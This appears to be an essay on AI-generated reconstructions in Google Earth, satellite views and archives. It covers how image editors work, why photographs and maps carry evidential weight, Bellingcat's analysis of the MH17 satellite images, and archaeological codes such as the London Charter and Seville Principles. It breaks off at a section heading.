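# AI-generated reconstructions inside maps, archives and satellite views

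## Record images, reconstructions and generated images

People use maps, satellite viewers and photo archives to check claims they have met elsewhere. A journalist compares a video of an explosion with the satellite view of the street where it supposedly happened. A historian looks at an old photograph to see whether a church once had a tower. Both assume that the reference image came from a camera. Generative AI, software trained on very large numbers of existing images to produce new ones, can now put generated images into the same tools. It can fill a ruin with people, put a building on an empty lot, or add detail that a blurred photograph lacks. Google added such a generator to Google Earth, its viewer for satellite and aerial imagery, on 30 July 2026 and withdrew it a day later.

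Many AI-generated reconstructions deceive nobody, and many of the images already in maps, archives and satellite views differ somewhat from raw photographs. Arguments about these images quickly go wrong when they rely only on the words "real" and "fake", so this section first defines some terms.

### Pompeii on one screen

A record image shows what a sensor captured at a known place and time. For example, an aerial photograph of Pompeii, the Roman town that Vesuvius buried in 79 AD, shows roofless walls, paved streets and any tourists who were there at the time.

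A reconstruction is a picture of something its maker inferred rather than observed, using partial evidence such as ruins, texts or comparable buildings. To show a Pompeian house as it once stood, an archaeologist can measure the surviving walls, infer an upper floor from beam holes, and base the roof on that of a better-preserved house elsewhere. The result might be a pencil drawing or a computer model, and a user can lay either over the satellite view at the house's exact location.

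A generated image is one in which an AI model produced some or all of the pixels, whether or not it started from a record image. In *Transform any place with Nano Banana in Google Earth*, which announced a feature using Google's Nano Banana image models, product manager Horowitz (2026) suggested an example for teachers. They could zoom in on the ruins of a Roman town and ask for a "hyper-realistic view" of it in 78 AD, the year before Vesuvius erupted. The ruins on the screen would turn into a busy Roman street.

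A generated image can also be a reconstruction, because "generated" describes how the image was made and "reconstruction" describes what supports it. An archaeologist could use an AI model to render a house whose form they had carefully argued for, and publish the reasoning next to the image. Archaeologists call such an account paradata, and the London Charter, their code for computer visualisation, calls for it. But the classroom prompt was a single sentence typed by a teacher, and nobody chose the height of the houses for reasons that others could examine.

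News organisations already have standard terms for some of these distinctions. IPTC's *Digital Source Type*, a list from the news industry's technical standards body, has separate entries for media captured from real life by a camera, created by a person with non-generative tools, edited by someone using generative AI, and created entirely by a generative model. It has no entry for reconstructions. A hand-built digital model of a Pompeian house and a digital cartoon of a dragon would both come under "digital creation", because the categories are based on how people make a file, not on what evidence they had.

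### How a model edits a captured view

According to Google's help page *Generate images with Nano Banana (Experimental)*, a user who wants to generate an image frames a view in Google Earth and clicks a button, which captures that view as the "base image". The user then describes the change in a text box, waits a few moments, and can refine the result with another prompt.

Google has published little about what happens between input and output. The model card, *Gemini 3.1 Flash Image* (Google DeepMind, 2026), describes the architecture only as "based on Gemini 3 Flash", the company's general-purpose model. Developers of open models have published more, and their editors take the same inputs and give the same kind of output, though Google's may work differently inside. *FLUX.1 Kontext* (Batifol, Diagne and colleagues, 2025) describes one such editor, and *RegionE* (Chen, Zeng and colleagues,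 2025) sets out the design that editor shares with two others.

The software first compresses the captured view into a grid of tokens, lists of numbers that each represent a small patch of the picture. It also turns the text prompt into tokens, then adds a third set, about as large as the picture's, filled with random noise. The model takes in all three sets and calculates a small adjustment that moves the noise closer to a picture fitting both the view and the prompt. It repeats this many times, changing only the noise. A decoder then turns the finished tokens into pixels.

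The model acquires this ability from examples. Batifol and colleagues collected millions of them, each made up of an input picture, an instruction and the picture that ought to result. In training, the software blends the desired picture x₀ with pure noise x₁ in some proportion t:

x_t = (1 − t)·x₀ + t·x₁

The model has to estimate x₁ − x₀, the direction from picture to noise, using the blend, the input picture and the instruction. Once it does this well, it can produce a picture by starting from pure noise at t = 1 and following the direction backwards, step by step, to t = 0. The model has learned a probability distribution, p(x | y, c), which describes how likely each output picture x is, given an input picture y and an instruction c. A user who runs the Pompeii prompt twice may therefore get two streets with different shopfronts and awnings. Both fit the ruins and the prompt, and there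 is no more evidence for one than for the other.

This explains why so much of the original view, including the street layout, camera angle and direction of the light, survives an edit. The tokens of the captured view are present at every step, and in a training example for a local edit, the desired picture mostly matches the input wherever the instruction asks for no change. New objects tend to pick up matching shadows because objects in the training pictures have them. Coordinates survive because they were stored separately from the pixels. When a user saved a generated picture, Google Earth attached it to a placemark and stored the camera view, so anyone opening the project could return to the same angle. The Map Room (2026), a blog about maps, quotes the researcher Henk van Ess as saying that "the invented thing is welded to genuine coordinates".

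The added content has no such anchor. A shutter in the generated street comes from patterns across the training pictures and cannot be traced to a particular find at Pompeii. Letting the model look things up helps only a little. Google's guide for software developers, *Nano Banana image generation*, describes an option that lets the model fetch pictures from the web as visual context and return links to the pages they came from. Those links apply to the image as a whole, so a viewer still cannot tell which page a particular roof is based on. Google DeepMind promises "historically accurate scenes" in its model card, but acknowledges under known limitations that the model is "still limited" in world knowledge, 3D reasoning and factuality, which are the abilities that matter for a picture of a Roman town.

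In the open models, the untouched parts of an edited view are, strictly, copies of the record, usually very good ones. Chen and colleagues found that existing editors run the same generation process over the entire image, including areas that end up looking unchanged. Compression alone alters the image. When Batifol and colleagues passed 4,096 photographs through their encoder and decoder with no edit, the results differed from the originals by an amount that works out at roughly 3 percent of the brightness range for a typical pixel, which is too little to notice by eye. Editing can also make larger changes that the instruction didn't call for. *Rethinking Where to Edit* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows a model producing plausible results while also beautifying a person and moving an elephant.

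### Where processing ends and invention begins

Satellite viewers were full of composite images long before AI-generated reconstructions. Satellite imagery reaches Google as separate red, green and blue images plus a more detailed panchromatic one. Google data strategist Matt Manolides explains in *Ask a Techspert* (Schottenfels, 2020) that the company combines these, works out where on the ground they belong, and stitches together pictures from many providers, dates and lighting conditions.

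The zoomed-out view of the globe involves even more work. *Only clear skies on Google Maps and Earth* (Hancher, 2013) compares the usual method to making a quilt, and describes a new mosaic for which Google analysed sometimes dozens of satellite photographs of a single spot to compute one clear view of it. A later version, described in Google's *Keeping Earth up to date and looking great*, used the clearest pixels from millions of images. By 2024, according to *3 imagery updates to Google Earth and Maps* (Marquardt, 2024), an AI model was identifying clouds, shadows and haze for removal while leaving snow and ice in place. Google makes the 3D buildings by photogrammetry, which involves aligning overlapping photographs and calculating distances from them. *Google Maps 101* (Escobar, 2019) shows a model of the Arc de Triomphe made this way from aerial and street-level pictures.

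The combined image shows a planet with no clouds anywhere, which no camera has ever photographed. The joins between the source images are sometimes visible. Schottenfels describes working ships that look sunken because of how the imagery is layered, and aircraft that appear as a row of differently coloured planes because the camera photographs each colour separately.

The "known time" of a record image can also be imprecise, sometimes covering a window of several months. Google's *How images are collected*, another help page, explains that a mosaic may have a range of dates, of which the viewer displays the oldest. The 3D imagery has no date because it combines images from flights on several dates, and some dates are wrong or lost. Pixel Envy's *How to Plant a Nuclear Plant in Iran* quotes van Ess as saying of Google's street-level and overhead imagery that "every frame of it is dated", which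 is too generous.

A workable test still separates such processing from the Roman street. The test is whether a sensor ever received light from a given object at that place. The sunken ship passes because a ship was there. A field from under the clouds also passes, even if the pixels next to it date from another month. Colour correction is acceptable too, because it applies a rule to measured values. The people in the street of 78 AD fail because no sensor ever recorded them.

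The use of AI does not by itself determine which category an image belongs to. Google uses its cloud model to help decide which measurements to keep, and IPTC treats this kind of processing as capture, since its definition of a multi-frame picture "sampled from real life" explicitly allows merging by non-generative AI. IPTC has a separate term for sharpening and noise reduction that leave the main content unchanged. Editing with a generative model falls into another category.

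Some cases are hard to classify. Software builds a 3D model by stretching a surface between the points it measured, and it fills in any wall that every camera missed in the same way. Manolides also told Schottenfels that machine learning helps to "improve resolution", without explaining how. The result is still a record if the software takes fine detail from the panchromatic image, but if it uses super-resolution, in which a model adds detail that no sensor captured, the result contains invented detail, even if it looks like a better photograph.

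### Forgery, mistaken reconstruction and unnoticed invention

IPTC deliberately left the word "deepfake" out of its vocabulary because its terms describe how a media object was made, not the intent behind it. People who work on detection often include intent in the definition. For example, *Towards a satellite image manipulation and deepfake localization benchmark dataset* (2026) defines deepfakes as highly realistic synthetic imagery "produced for malicious purposes". Both usages are reasonable, but together they miss many of the problems with generated images in reference tools.

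The familiar case is deliberate forgery, in which someone makes a false picture and wants others to believe it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Google Introduces Deepfake Satellite Imagery* (2026) includes a view of two Russian missile silos, one real and one added with Google Earth's generator. The image is a demonstration, not a forgery, because the caption explains the trick. It would become a forgery if someone posted it as evidence of a Russian build-up. Forgery can also remove things. The Federation has documented mapping companies blurring military sites, as well as a Dutch company that sold the Federation a doctored image of an air base. Crude blurring unintentionally draws attention to what it hides, whereas a generator could replace a silo with ordinary-looking farmland.

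In other cases the maker is honest but the viewer misreads the image. For OpenBible.info's *Rewilding Jerusalem with Nano Banana Pro*, a blogger used an AI model to remove every road and building from a view of the Jerusalem area, added the outline of the city walls in Jesus's time, and laid the result over the terrain in Google Earth. The post calls the image a "fake satellite view" and its vegetation "hypothetical". But the image has an effective resolution of about 1.2 metres per pixel, which the post compares to that of an expensive satellite photograph, and nobody knows the plant cover of ancient Jerusalem in that much detail. A viewer who sees the image without the post can judge it only by its appearance, and it looks like a measurement.

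In the third situation, the first person misled is the tool's user. One of Google's sample prompts asks for a street with more trees and dedicated bike lanes. A planner who types it will look closely at the trees and the lanes. He and colleagues' example of the wandering elephant suggests that the model might also shift a roofline. If it does, the planner has no particular reason to check and may pass the picture on in good faith. The same can happen to an archivist who asks only for a sharper photograph.

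These situations need different remedies. A clear label may well keep people from misreading the Jerusalem map, but a forger will leave the label off, and the planner cannot write an accurate one without knowing that the roofline moved. *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (Jia, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) proposes calling an image synthetic, for a given purpose, only when a generative step has materially changed the property being examined. By that definition, the planner's picture might still be good evidence of which way the street runs, but not of how tall the houses are.

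### Screenshots and lost context

Jia and colleagues divide media into its visible content, the records attached to it, and the context available to the person judging it. Google Earth shows all of these on one screen. People using the generator had the picture, a visible watermark, a button to switch between before and after, and the memory of typing a prompt, while people using the ordinary viewer have the picture, the imagery date if there is one, and the provider's name.

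A screenshot copies the pixels inside a rectangle to a new file, without the information about their origin stored in the old file or the program. The new file has no before-and-after button. The date, the provider's name and the visible watermark survive only if they fall inside the rectangle and nobody crops them out later. Google's generator also put a hidden watermark into the pixels, but, as Tech Brew notes, checking for it is an extra step that viewers have to think to take.

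Google had blocked direct downloads of generated images from Google Earth, but people still shared them. *Google Earth slams the brakes on Gemini image generation* (Schenck, 2026) reproduces the company's statement on withdrawing the feature, which refers to "people sharing screenshots of generated imagery" in apparent breach of its policies. A screenshot from a Google viewer does not look suspicious in itself, because people normally share such imagery this way. Google News Initiative, the company's training programme for journalists, tells reporters who want a Street View picture for a story to take a screenshot on their computer and add a credit.

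Even careful labelling can fail at this point. IPTC defines "screen capture" as a capture of the contents of a screen, so an editor could truthfully apply the term to a screenshot of either the ruins of Pompeii or the generated street.

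## Why photographs, maps and satellite views are taken as evidence

A screenshot of a generated street can mislead people only if they are already inclined to believe screenshots of real ones. They believe them because of documentary authority, the trust people give an image when they take it for a record and not an interpretation. Philosophers, historians of science and geographers explain this trust in different ways. If it comes from how a picture looks, a good enough fake gets all of it, but if it comes from dates, archives and the people who keep them, a forger has much more to counterfeit.

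### Seeing through a photograph

The philosopher Kendall Walton offered a bold explanation in *Transparent pictures* (1984), arguing that photographs are transparent. He meant that someone who looks at an old family photograph literally sees the dead ancestor, much as an astronomer sees a distant planet through a telescope.

In *On The Epistemic Value of Photographs*, Cohen and Meskin describe the reasoning for treating photographs as evidence, then reject it. On this view, a photograph depends on its scene, so if the sitter had smiled instead of frowning, the picture would have been different. A careful painting may also depend on its sitter, but only through what the painter believed about the sitter. A photograph doesn't depend on anyone's beliefs in this way, so it can show a passer-by whom the photographer never noticed.

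In the generated picture of the street at Pompeii, the paving depends on how the Romans laid the street, so it would look different if they had laid it at another angle. The shutters don't depend on the real ones, and would look the same even if the Romans had painted theirs green.

Few philosophers accept that people literally see their ancestors in photographs. In *Looking Again through Photographs*, Walton reports Edwin Martin's objection that footprints and seismograph traces also have purely mechanical causes, yet nobody sees an earthquake by looking at a trace. Cohen and Meskin object that a photograph, unlike a mirror, doesn't track where its object is. If a flower moves, its reflection changes, but a photograph of the flower stays the same when someone carries it into the next room, even though the flower now lies in a different direction. Earlier critics had said that a person must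 know roughly where an object is in order to see it. Walton answered that a viewer could surely see a carnation reflected through a long chain of mirrors without any idea of where it stood. Cohen and Meskin avoid that counterexample by requiring only that the process carry information about the object's location, whatever the viewer believes. They mean this in the sense that a thermometer carries information about a room, because its reading would be different if the temperature were.

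A photograph carries information about how a thing looks but not about where it is in relation to the viewer. Cohen and Meskin think this makes photographs especially useful because they can be used anywhere. A satellite viewer adds the location of what is pictured, and often the date. An accurate portrait can carry the same information about a face as a photograph, but people do not treat portraits as evidence. Cohen and Meskin's explanation is that people sort pictures into familiar types and hold background beliefs about each type. They expect photographs to be accurate, but think paintings may or may not be. The same habit can lead people to trust drawings, as when bird-watchers rely on the illustrations in a field guide.

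If this is right, people trust a picture because it looks like a type they trust, and they will mistakenly trust a photorealistic generated image for the same reason. The main reply is that the type matters less than the people behind it. A thermometer is informative only if somebody built it well and maintains it. *Deepfakes and the epistemic apocalypse* (Habgood-Coote, 2023) extends that point to cameras, drawing on the philosophers Sandy Goldberg and Dominic Lopes. It argues that someone who believes a photograph relies on a practice of taking, editing and publishing photographs, and on the norms that its members enforce. A press photograph and an anonymous post may therefore deserve different amounts of trust even if they look identical.

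### Leaving people out of the picture

Cohen and Meskin say that beliefs about types of picture depend partly on history and might have turned out otherwise. The historians Daston and Galison (1992) describe some of that history, in which scientists of the later nineteenth century came to regard their own interpretations as a danger. The physiologist Étienne-Jules Marey and others turned to photographs and recording instruments to make atlases, the reference collections of pictures that the observational sciences relied on. They wanted to keep their own hopes from distorting the picture of a fossil or a bird. Daston and Galison call this ideal mechanical objectivity.

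The photograph became the emblem of objectivity because the camera seemed to eliminate human agency. Likeness to the subject had little to do with it. In a passage that the University of Virginia hosts online, Daston and Galison point out that many paintings resembled their subjects better than early photographs did, if only because paintings had colour.

Marey valued the absence of a human hand because the scene itself then determined the picture. An image model also leaves people out, in a sense, since nobody draws the shutters, but the scene does not determine the generated image.

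According to Galison's *Picturing Objectivity* (2006), twentieth-century scientists also questioned mechanical objectivity and wanted more interpretation, with open use of intuition and expertise. Google's cloud-free view of the planet needed this kind of judgement, since somebody had to decide to remove clouds and keep snow. Pictures that involve such choices can still be evidence, as long as other people can find out what the choices were.

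### The authority of maps

People also trust maps, even though someone has to draw them. geo.fyi's *Cartography, Politics and Society* (2020) describes how map users have long tended to see maps as objective and factual. The geographer J. B. Harley thought that cartographers encouraged this. Harley (1989) advised historians to start from the premise that "cartography is seldom what cartographers say it is", and saw the scientific language of computer mapping as more of the same rhetoric. Somebody decides which places get names and in whose language, and Harley held that even naming a feature is often a political act.

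In Open Forum's *Data literacy is the best weapon against fake satellite images*, the geographer Bo Zhao paraphrases Mark Monmonier's argument in *How to Lie with Maps* that every map tells white lies, because a flat map of a round planet must distort something. Zhao thinks satellite photographs are riskier because they seem authoritative, so people forget that they have limits like any other data. For example, a satellite view of the destroyed bridge at Irpin, in Ukraine, could not show the people sheltering underneath.

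Contrary to Harley, a selective map can still be right about what it includes. geo.fyi, though sympathetic to Harley, notes an older view that maps hold both objective and subjective elements. A mapmaker who leaves out every footpath still places a bridge at a particular bend in the river, and a traveller can check whether it is there. The cartography Harley criticised has also changed. The GIS&T Body of Knowledge's *Cartography and Power*, a reference work for geographers, notes that mapping tools and theories of power have both changed drastically since 1989. A projection, one of Monmonier's white lies, distorts by a known rule that a reader can learn and correct for, but no such rule exists for an invented missile silo.

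### Recordings as a check on what people say

Rini (2020) argues in *Deepfakes and the Epistemic Backstop* that audio and video recordings give society a way to check testimony, the source of most of what people know. Recordings can correct false testimony after the fact. Richard Nixon denied for months that he had known of the Watergate cover-up, until a tape from June 1972 showed that he had, and he resigned within weeks. Recordings also discourage lies, because anyone who describes a public event knows that somebody may have filmed it.

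Rini gives an example that is close to the everyday use of a reference tool. In a Berlin museum, Rini saw Leo von Klenze's 1857 painting of a ruined temple at Agrigento, in Sicily. Rini, who had been to Agrigento, felt that something was wrong with it. A photograph showed that the temple and the city do not line up as Klenze had arranged them. Rini could use the photograph to correct the painting because relying on it did not mean taking a painter's word for the view.

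Rini's main fear is that people will stop believing recordings, rather than that they will believe fakes. The legal scholars Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron call one form of this danger the "liar's dividend". Once the public knows that software can fabricate convincing recordings, a guilty person can dismiss a genuine one as fake. In a related case in Gabon in late 2018, some opponents of President Ali Bongo, who had not appeared in public since suffering a stroke, said a video of him was machine-made. Rini thinks it probably was not, but the accusation contributed to an attempted coup. The accusers may have believed what they said, so people can reject genuine evidence even when nobody is lying.

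The natural objection is that photographs still count as evidence, even though people have known for decades that anyone can alter them with Photoshop. Rini answers, among other things, that moving recordings affect people more strongly than stills, and that machine learning lets a forger respond efficiently to a challenge. When somebody doubts a recording today, a second one that agrees with it is strong support, but a forger with a generator can produce the second one too. Satellite views are stills, so the first argument does not apply to them, but the second does because a user can ask a generator for the same bomb crater from another angle.

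Lopes, whom Habgood-Coote quotes, argues instead that digital editing caused no catastrophe because the professions that use photographs as evidence consider manipulation unprofessional and punish it. Habgood-Coote adds that testimony may not need a special foundation, because people can check many witnesses against one another. Both points are persuasive for newsrooms and courts, but less so for a screenshot from an account that nobody can trace, because its owner has no reputation to lose.

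### How fakes weaken true pictures

In *The Epistemic Threat of Deepfakes* (2020), the philosopher Don Fallis gives a probabilistic argument that fakes reduce the amount of information genuine videos carry. Harris (2022), in *Real Fakes*, explains the idea with Fallis's example of the venomous coral snake and the harmless king snakes that resemble it. The coloured bands are a reliable warning where only coral snakes live, but a weaker one where king snakes live too, even though the coral snakes themselves are no different.

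The effect is easy to calculate with some invented figures. Suppose that 1 percent of rumours of a certain kind, say about explosions at military bases, are true. Suppose also that an apparent satellite image of the damage turns up in 90 percent of the true cases and 0.1 percent of the false ones. Bayes' rule gives the belief that a viewer should have after seeing an image:

P(true | image) = P(image | true) · P(true) / [P(image | true) · P(true) + P(image | false) · P(false)]

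Suppose that out of 10,000 rumours, 100 are true, and 90 of those come with an image. About 10 of the 9,900 false rumours also come with one. Roughly 90 of every 100 images then belong to true rumours, so seeing an image should raise belief in a rumour from 1 percent to about 90 percent.

Now suppose a cheap generator raises the share of false rumours with an image from 0.1 to 5 percent. There are still 90 genuine images, but 495 false rumours now have images too. An image should then raise belief in a rumour only to 90 out of 585, or about 15 percent. Fallis uses the philosopher Brian Skyrms's theory of signals, in which the information a signal carries about an event depends on how much it raises the event's probability. On a logarithmic scale, an image carried about 6.5 bits before the generator and 3.9 bits afterwards.

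Fifteen percent is still fifteen times the starting figure. An official who dismisses the picture because "it could be AI" also makes a mistake by treating weakened evidence as no evidence, and the liar's dividend depends on an audience that does the same.

Atencia-Linares and Artiga wrote the main reply to Fallis, *Deepfakes, shallow epistemic graves*. They accept that fakes produce more false positives but argue that the threat may be negligible. The arithmetic allows for both positions because the effect depends on how likely the viewer already thinks a claim is. If the viewer thinks it as likely as not, the same increase in fakes lowers the confidence an image warrants only from 99.9 to 95 percent. The large losses occur with surprising claims, which are often the ones people most want to check.

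Harris adds that only relevant and convincing fakes do damage. Many fake images of missile bases need not affect anyone's trust in a view of a suburban car park. Harris argues that the probable existence of fakes is enough to threaten knowledge. The damage doesn't depend simply on how many fakes exist, or on whether someone could make one, since people have long been able to fake photographs. An easy-to-use generator inside a popular map can therefore weaken genuine images as evidence before anyone posts a fake, to the extent that it makes one likely.

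Corroboration can recover much of the loss. With the generator in use, an image is 18 times as likely to appear if the rumour is true as if it is false. A second such image from an unconnected source multiplies the odds by 18 again and raises belief to about 77 percent. If the same person supplied both images, the second may add nothing.

### MH17 and the dated archive

On 17 July 2014 a missile brought down Malaysia Airlines Flight MH17 over eastern Ukraine, killing all 298 people on board. Four days later the Russian Ministry of Defence presented satellite images of a Ukrainian air-defence base near Donetsk. A Buk missile launcher stood in the vehicle yard in the image dated 14 July and was missing from the one dated 17 July. The images suggested that Ukrainian forces had moved the launcher out in time to shoot at the aircraft.

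Bellingcat, a group that establishes facts from public material (open-source investigation), tested the images in two ways. It first examined the files. Its *Forensic Analysis of Satellite Images Released by the Russian Ministry of Defense* (2015) used error level analysis, which looks for patches of a picture whose compression differs from the rest, and concluded that somebody had very probably added a cloud. This was the weak part of the report, and SatTrackCam (2016), a satellite tracker's blog, reported that professional image analysts called the analysis flawed. The files also carried traces of Photoshop, but adding a caption can leave the same traces.

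Bellingcat also compared the images with older views in Google Earth's archive. According to The Moscow Times (2015), the best clue was a leaking military vehicle. The pool of fluid beneath it grew from one archived view to the next between May and July, so its size roughly indicated when an image was taken.

This method relied on the date stamps in Google Earth. A participant in a forum discussion, *Bellingcat Analysis of Satellite Imagery Used In Russian Claims Against Ukraine*, objected that these are sometimes wrong, even by months. The archive also had views from 2 and 21 July but none from the day of the crash. Bellingcat used readers' donations to buy an image of the base that the satellite company DigitalGlobe had taken at 11:08 a.m. on 17 July, within 36 minutes of the time on the Russian image.

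Bellingcat's *Comparison of Digital Globe 17 July Satellite Imagery* (2015) lists the differences between the DigitalGlobe and Russian images. In the DigitalGlobe image the launcher was still in the yard, as it was in the Google Earth views from 30 May to 27 July. Other vehicles were parked differently. The Russian image dated 14 July showed vegetation and large patches of worn grass that were absent from the DigitalGlobe image, and the worn patches matched Google Earth's view of 30 May almost exactly. Bellingcat concluded that the Russian images dated from early June. An innocent mix-up was hard to believe, because the ministry had answered earlier criticism by insisting that its images were "absolutely accurate in terms of the location and time".

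A viewer would have learned very little here from close inspection for realism, because the base, the grass and the launcher were all real. If Bellingcat is right, the decisive falsehood was the date, which no detector of generated pixels would catch. It was exposed by a series of dated views that neither Russia nor Ukraine controlled. Google Earth later added the same DigitalGlobe image to its public archive, according to Kyiv Post's *Bellingcat group publishes satellite images confirming presence of Buk in eastern Ukraine*. Anyone who suspected Bellingcat of altering its copy could then look at another, though both copies came from a single satellite exposure and so counted as one observation.

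The arms-control analyst Jeffrey Lewis examined the Russian images with different forensic software. The Kharkiv Human Rights Protection Group quotes Bellingcat's founder, Eliot Higgins, as saying the images were "heavily edited". The Government of the Netherlands' *European Court of Human Rights* (2025) reports that in July 2025 the court held Russia responsible for the downing and for the suffering that its continued denials caused the victims' families.

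### Archives with parts missing

Independent custody of maps and images matters because the people who keep them sometimes have reasons to alter or withhold them. The Federation of American Scientists reports that Israel replaced several military facilities on its official map with fake farms, deserts or splotches of paint. In 2018 the Federation found that the Russian mapping service Yandex had blurred more than 300 military sites in Israel and Turkey. Google has blurred military sites and prisons in France and Belgium. In spring 2026 the satellite company Planet withheld its imagery of the Middle East for a time at the request of the Trump administration.

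These cases support Harley's suspicion of official maps, but they also show its limits. The Federation could identify the gaps because another company, often in a different country, usually offers an unblurred image of the same site. Such comparison becomes harder once a generator replaces crude blurring, because nobody would know which sites to check, and it fails if every company makes the same change.

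### Can a fake inherit a map's credibility?

Google's generator did not alter the archive. Deepfake Watch's *Can we trust Google Earth as evidence anymore?* reports Google's defence that generated images never appeared in the shared map for other users. An investigator who opened the viewer at the right coordinates would still find the real record, so the concern is about people who see only the screenshot. Henk van Ess told BBC Verify that a fake made in Google Earth need not be convincing on its own, because "it inherits the credibility of the map it was born on".

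Taken literally, this is a claim about viewers, and Cohen and Meskin's account helps to spell out what it requires. Viewers must recognise the picture as a Google Earth view, from its look, its lettering or a caption. They must already believe that such views are records and apply that belief to this picture, which they may not do if they know that the same program can also produce invented content. The connection with Google must also make them trust the picture more than they would trust an equally realistic aerial picture without it, since otherwise their trust comes from the fake's realism and isn't inherited from Google Earth.

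In the best-known example, someone used AI to add bomb damage to a genuine Google Earth view, dated 10 February 2025, of the US Navy's Fifth Fleet headquarters in Bahrain. Deepfake Watch says the picture circulated as an image of a strike on a facility in Qatar and drew 950,000 views before fact-checkers caught it. The parked cars were in the same places as in the original. The number of views doesn't measure how many people believed the picture, and nobody knows how widely it would have spread if it hadn't been based on a Google Earth view. The forger also didn't need an AI generator built into the map, although Pixel Envy notes that making such a fake outside the map takes a little more effort.

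Van Ess's claim is worth taking seriously on general grounds. Sorell (2022) argues in *Deepfakes and political misinformation in US elections* that a fake's believability does not necessarily depend on its technical quality, so its source could matter too. Still, *Can deepfakes manipulate us?*, a research review, describes an abundance of literature that speculates about harm. An experiment could test van Ess's claim directly.

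Researchers could randomly assign people to see the same generated picture of a damaged building inside a Google Earth window with coordinates and a date, inside the window of an invented map service, or without a window, and ask them whether the damage really occurred. If more people believe the picture in the invented service's window than the bare picture, a map interface is persuasive in itself. If even more believe it in the Google Earth window, Google's reputation probably contributes too. Repeating the test with genuine pictures would show whether the window helps people distinguish real damage from generated damage or only makes them more trusting.

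A second experiment could tell half the participants that the program can also generate images. This should reduce their belief in the fakes. If it reduces their belief in genuine views just as much, the warning would make it easier for liars to dismiss real evidence as fake. The researchers would know what share of the pictures was fake, so they could tell some participants that figure and use Bayes' rule to calculate how much belief should fall. They could also give participants a web browser and record how many check the real map. This would matter most for journalists and investigators, who may trust Google Earth more than other people do but are also more likely to check.

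## How archaeologists tried to keep reconstructions honest

Archaeologists faced the problem of overly convincing pictures long before Google Earth had an image generator. By the early 1990s they were building computer models of ruined temples and houses, and some soon worried that visitors, and even colleagues, would take the results for established fact. These models involved no AI. A person had decided where to place every wall, usually after studying the excavation records, and could have explained each decision, but viewers couldn't tell from the finished picture that anyone had made one.

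### Early warnings

Miller and Richards (1995) warned in *The Good, the Bad, and the Downright Misleading* that a computer model can look like the definitive version of the past when it is only one possible interpretation, as Unger, Dzurilla and colleagues (2026) summarise it in *Breathing Life into Archaeological Archives*. Miller and Richards also suspected that a wish to show off advanced graphics was driving much of the work. Roberts and Ryan (1997), in *Alternative Archaeological Representations within Virtual Worlds*, agreed with this criticism and added that some of the images then appearing on the web were too realistic for the very incomplete evidence behind them.

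Eiteljorg (2000), in *The Compelling Computer Image*, feared that even fairly sophisticated viewers would accept computer reconstructions uncritically. *Reconstructions or Fantasies?*, a section of the article, describes how one of Eiteljorg's students tried to reconstruct a house at Olynthus, a Greek city of the fourth century BC, using design software. She had a ground plan and knew scholars' published reconstructions of houses there, but she got stuck almost at once because the columns would not fit both the dining room roof and the balcony. She was shocked to find that the evidence could not support the published pictures. Eiteljorg thought a good reconstruction was still possible, but that it would contain as much conjecture as fact.

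A ground plan doesn't show how tall a column was, but a 3D model has to give it a height. Choosing such details shows the modeller exactly where the evidence runs out. People who see the finished house get the impression that the evidence is complete, because the modeller has filled every gap.

Eiteljorg quotes Martin Emele, who worked on visualisations of Çatal Hüyük, a prehistoric settlement in Turkey. Emele found that more advanced technology made both audiences and creators more inclined to believe a reconstruction was authentic. He thought that even scholars credited the computer with a kind of impartial intelligence.

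Eiteljorg also worried that invented images could distort what people remember. In *The Double-Edged Sword*, another part of the article, Eiteljorg admits that a general sense of how corrupt Greek politics was in the 1960s came from *Z*, a partly fictional film, rather than from studying the period. Eiteljorg then decided not to watch Oliver Stone's *JFK*, to avoid mixing its invented scenes with real memories of the Kennedy assassination. One person's experience shows only why the idea seemed plausible, but it led to a practical rule that people should see the actual remains before they see a realistic reconstruction, because nobody can make them forget the persuasive picture afterward.

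### What the London Charter and the Seville Principles require

A symposium at the British Academy in 2006 produced the London Charter, whose current version dates from February 2009. The reasoning behind it starts from a difference between articles and pictures, which Denard (2012) describes in *A New Introduction to the London Charter*. A scholar who writes an article has to present the sources, weigh them and reach a conclusion in some order, so readers can see where the argument might go wrong. A picture of a building presents the conclusion all at once. However carefully its makers worked, the image alone does not show how they reached that conclusion, and other scholars cannot argue with it.

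The London Charter's *Principle 4*, on documentation, contains the main remedy. Makers should tell users whether they are looking at a site as it stands today, an evidence-based restoration or a hypothetical reconstruction, and how much of it is uncertain. They should also publish a complete list of their sources, along with their paradata, which the Charter's *Glossary* defines as information about "human processes of understanding and interpretation of data objects".

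Suppose an archaeologist finds a row of holes in a wall at Pompeii and adds an upper floor to the reconstruction of the house. A photograph of the holes is a source. The paradata would be a note explaining why the archaeologist thought the holes held floor beams rather than, say, supports for a shelf, and which other houses made that seem likely. Someone who disagrees can then point to the step in the reasoning they dispute.

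Under Principle 4, makers should also identify the important hypothetical "dependency relationships" in a model, where changing one part would force a change in another. The glossary's example is a door whose height determines the height of its frame. These dependencies can form long chains. If the height of a temple's roof depends on its columns, and somebody guessed the columns from a single broken drum, the roof is also a guess, even if it follows from the columns by sound engineering. A viewer might count the fit between these features as evidence for them, although they were all inferred from the same drum.

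Archaeologists then wrote a more specific code for their own field. The International Council on Monuments and Sites, a professional body for conservation, ratified the final version of these Seville Principles in 2017. López-Menchero and Grande (2018), in *The Principles of the Seville Charter*, give an earlier wording. It should always be possible to tell what is real from what is not, and a visualisation should distinguish four things:

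- remains still in their original place
- original pieces that somebody has put back
- areas that restorers have physically rebuilt
- areas that exist only in the computer

The team making a reconstruction should include archaeologists, preferably the ones who directed the dig. Makers should judge the reconstruction by its rigour, not by how spectacular it looks.

Some of these rules are hard to follow together. The Seville Principles call it a historical falsehood to keep showing "lifeless cities, lonely buildings or dead landscapes", and ask for people of different sizes and buildings in varying states of repair instead of an idyllic past full of people who look like models. This is sensible, since Roman streets had people in them, but individual people are among the least certain things in any reconstruction. An archaeologist may know where a street ran to within a few centimetres and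 know nothing about who walked down it, so a team that adds people must work harder to follow the rule about separating what is real from what is not.

The rule on alternatives is also weaker than it sounds, because makers should offer different versions only when these have equal scientific validity. Otherwise, they should endorse only the main hypothesis. If the evidence favours one form of roof by sixty to forty, visitors may see only that roof. *Authority and authenticity in future archaeological visualisation* (Frankland and Earl, 2011) reports the concern that showing a single version increases viewers' faith in it.

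### The Library of Pantainos

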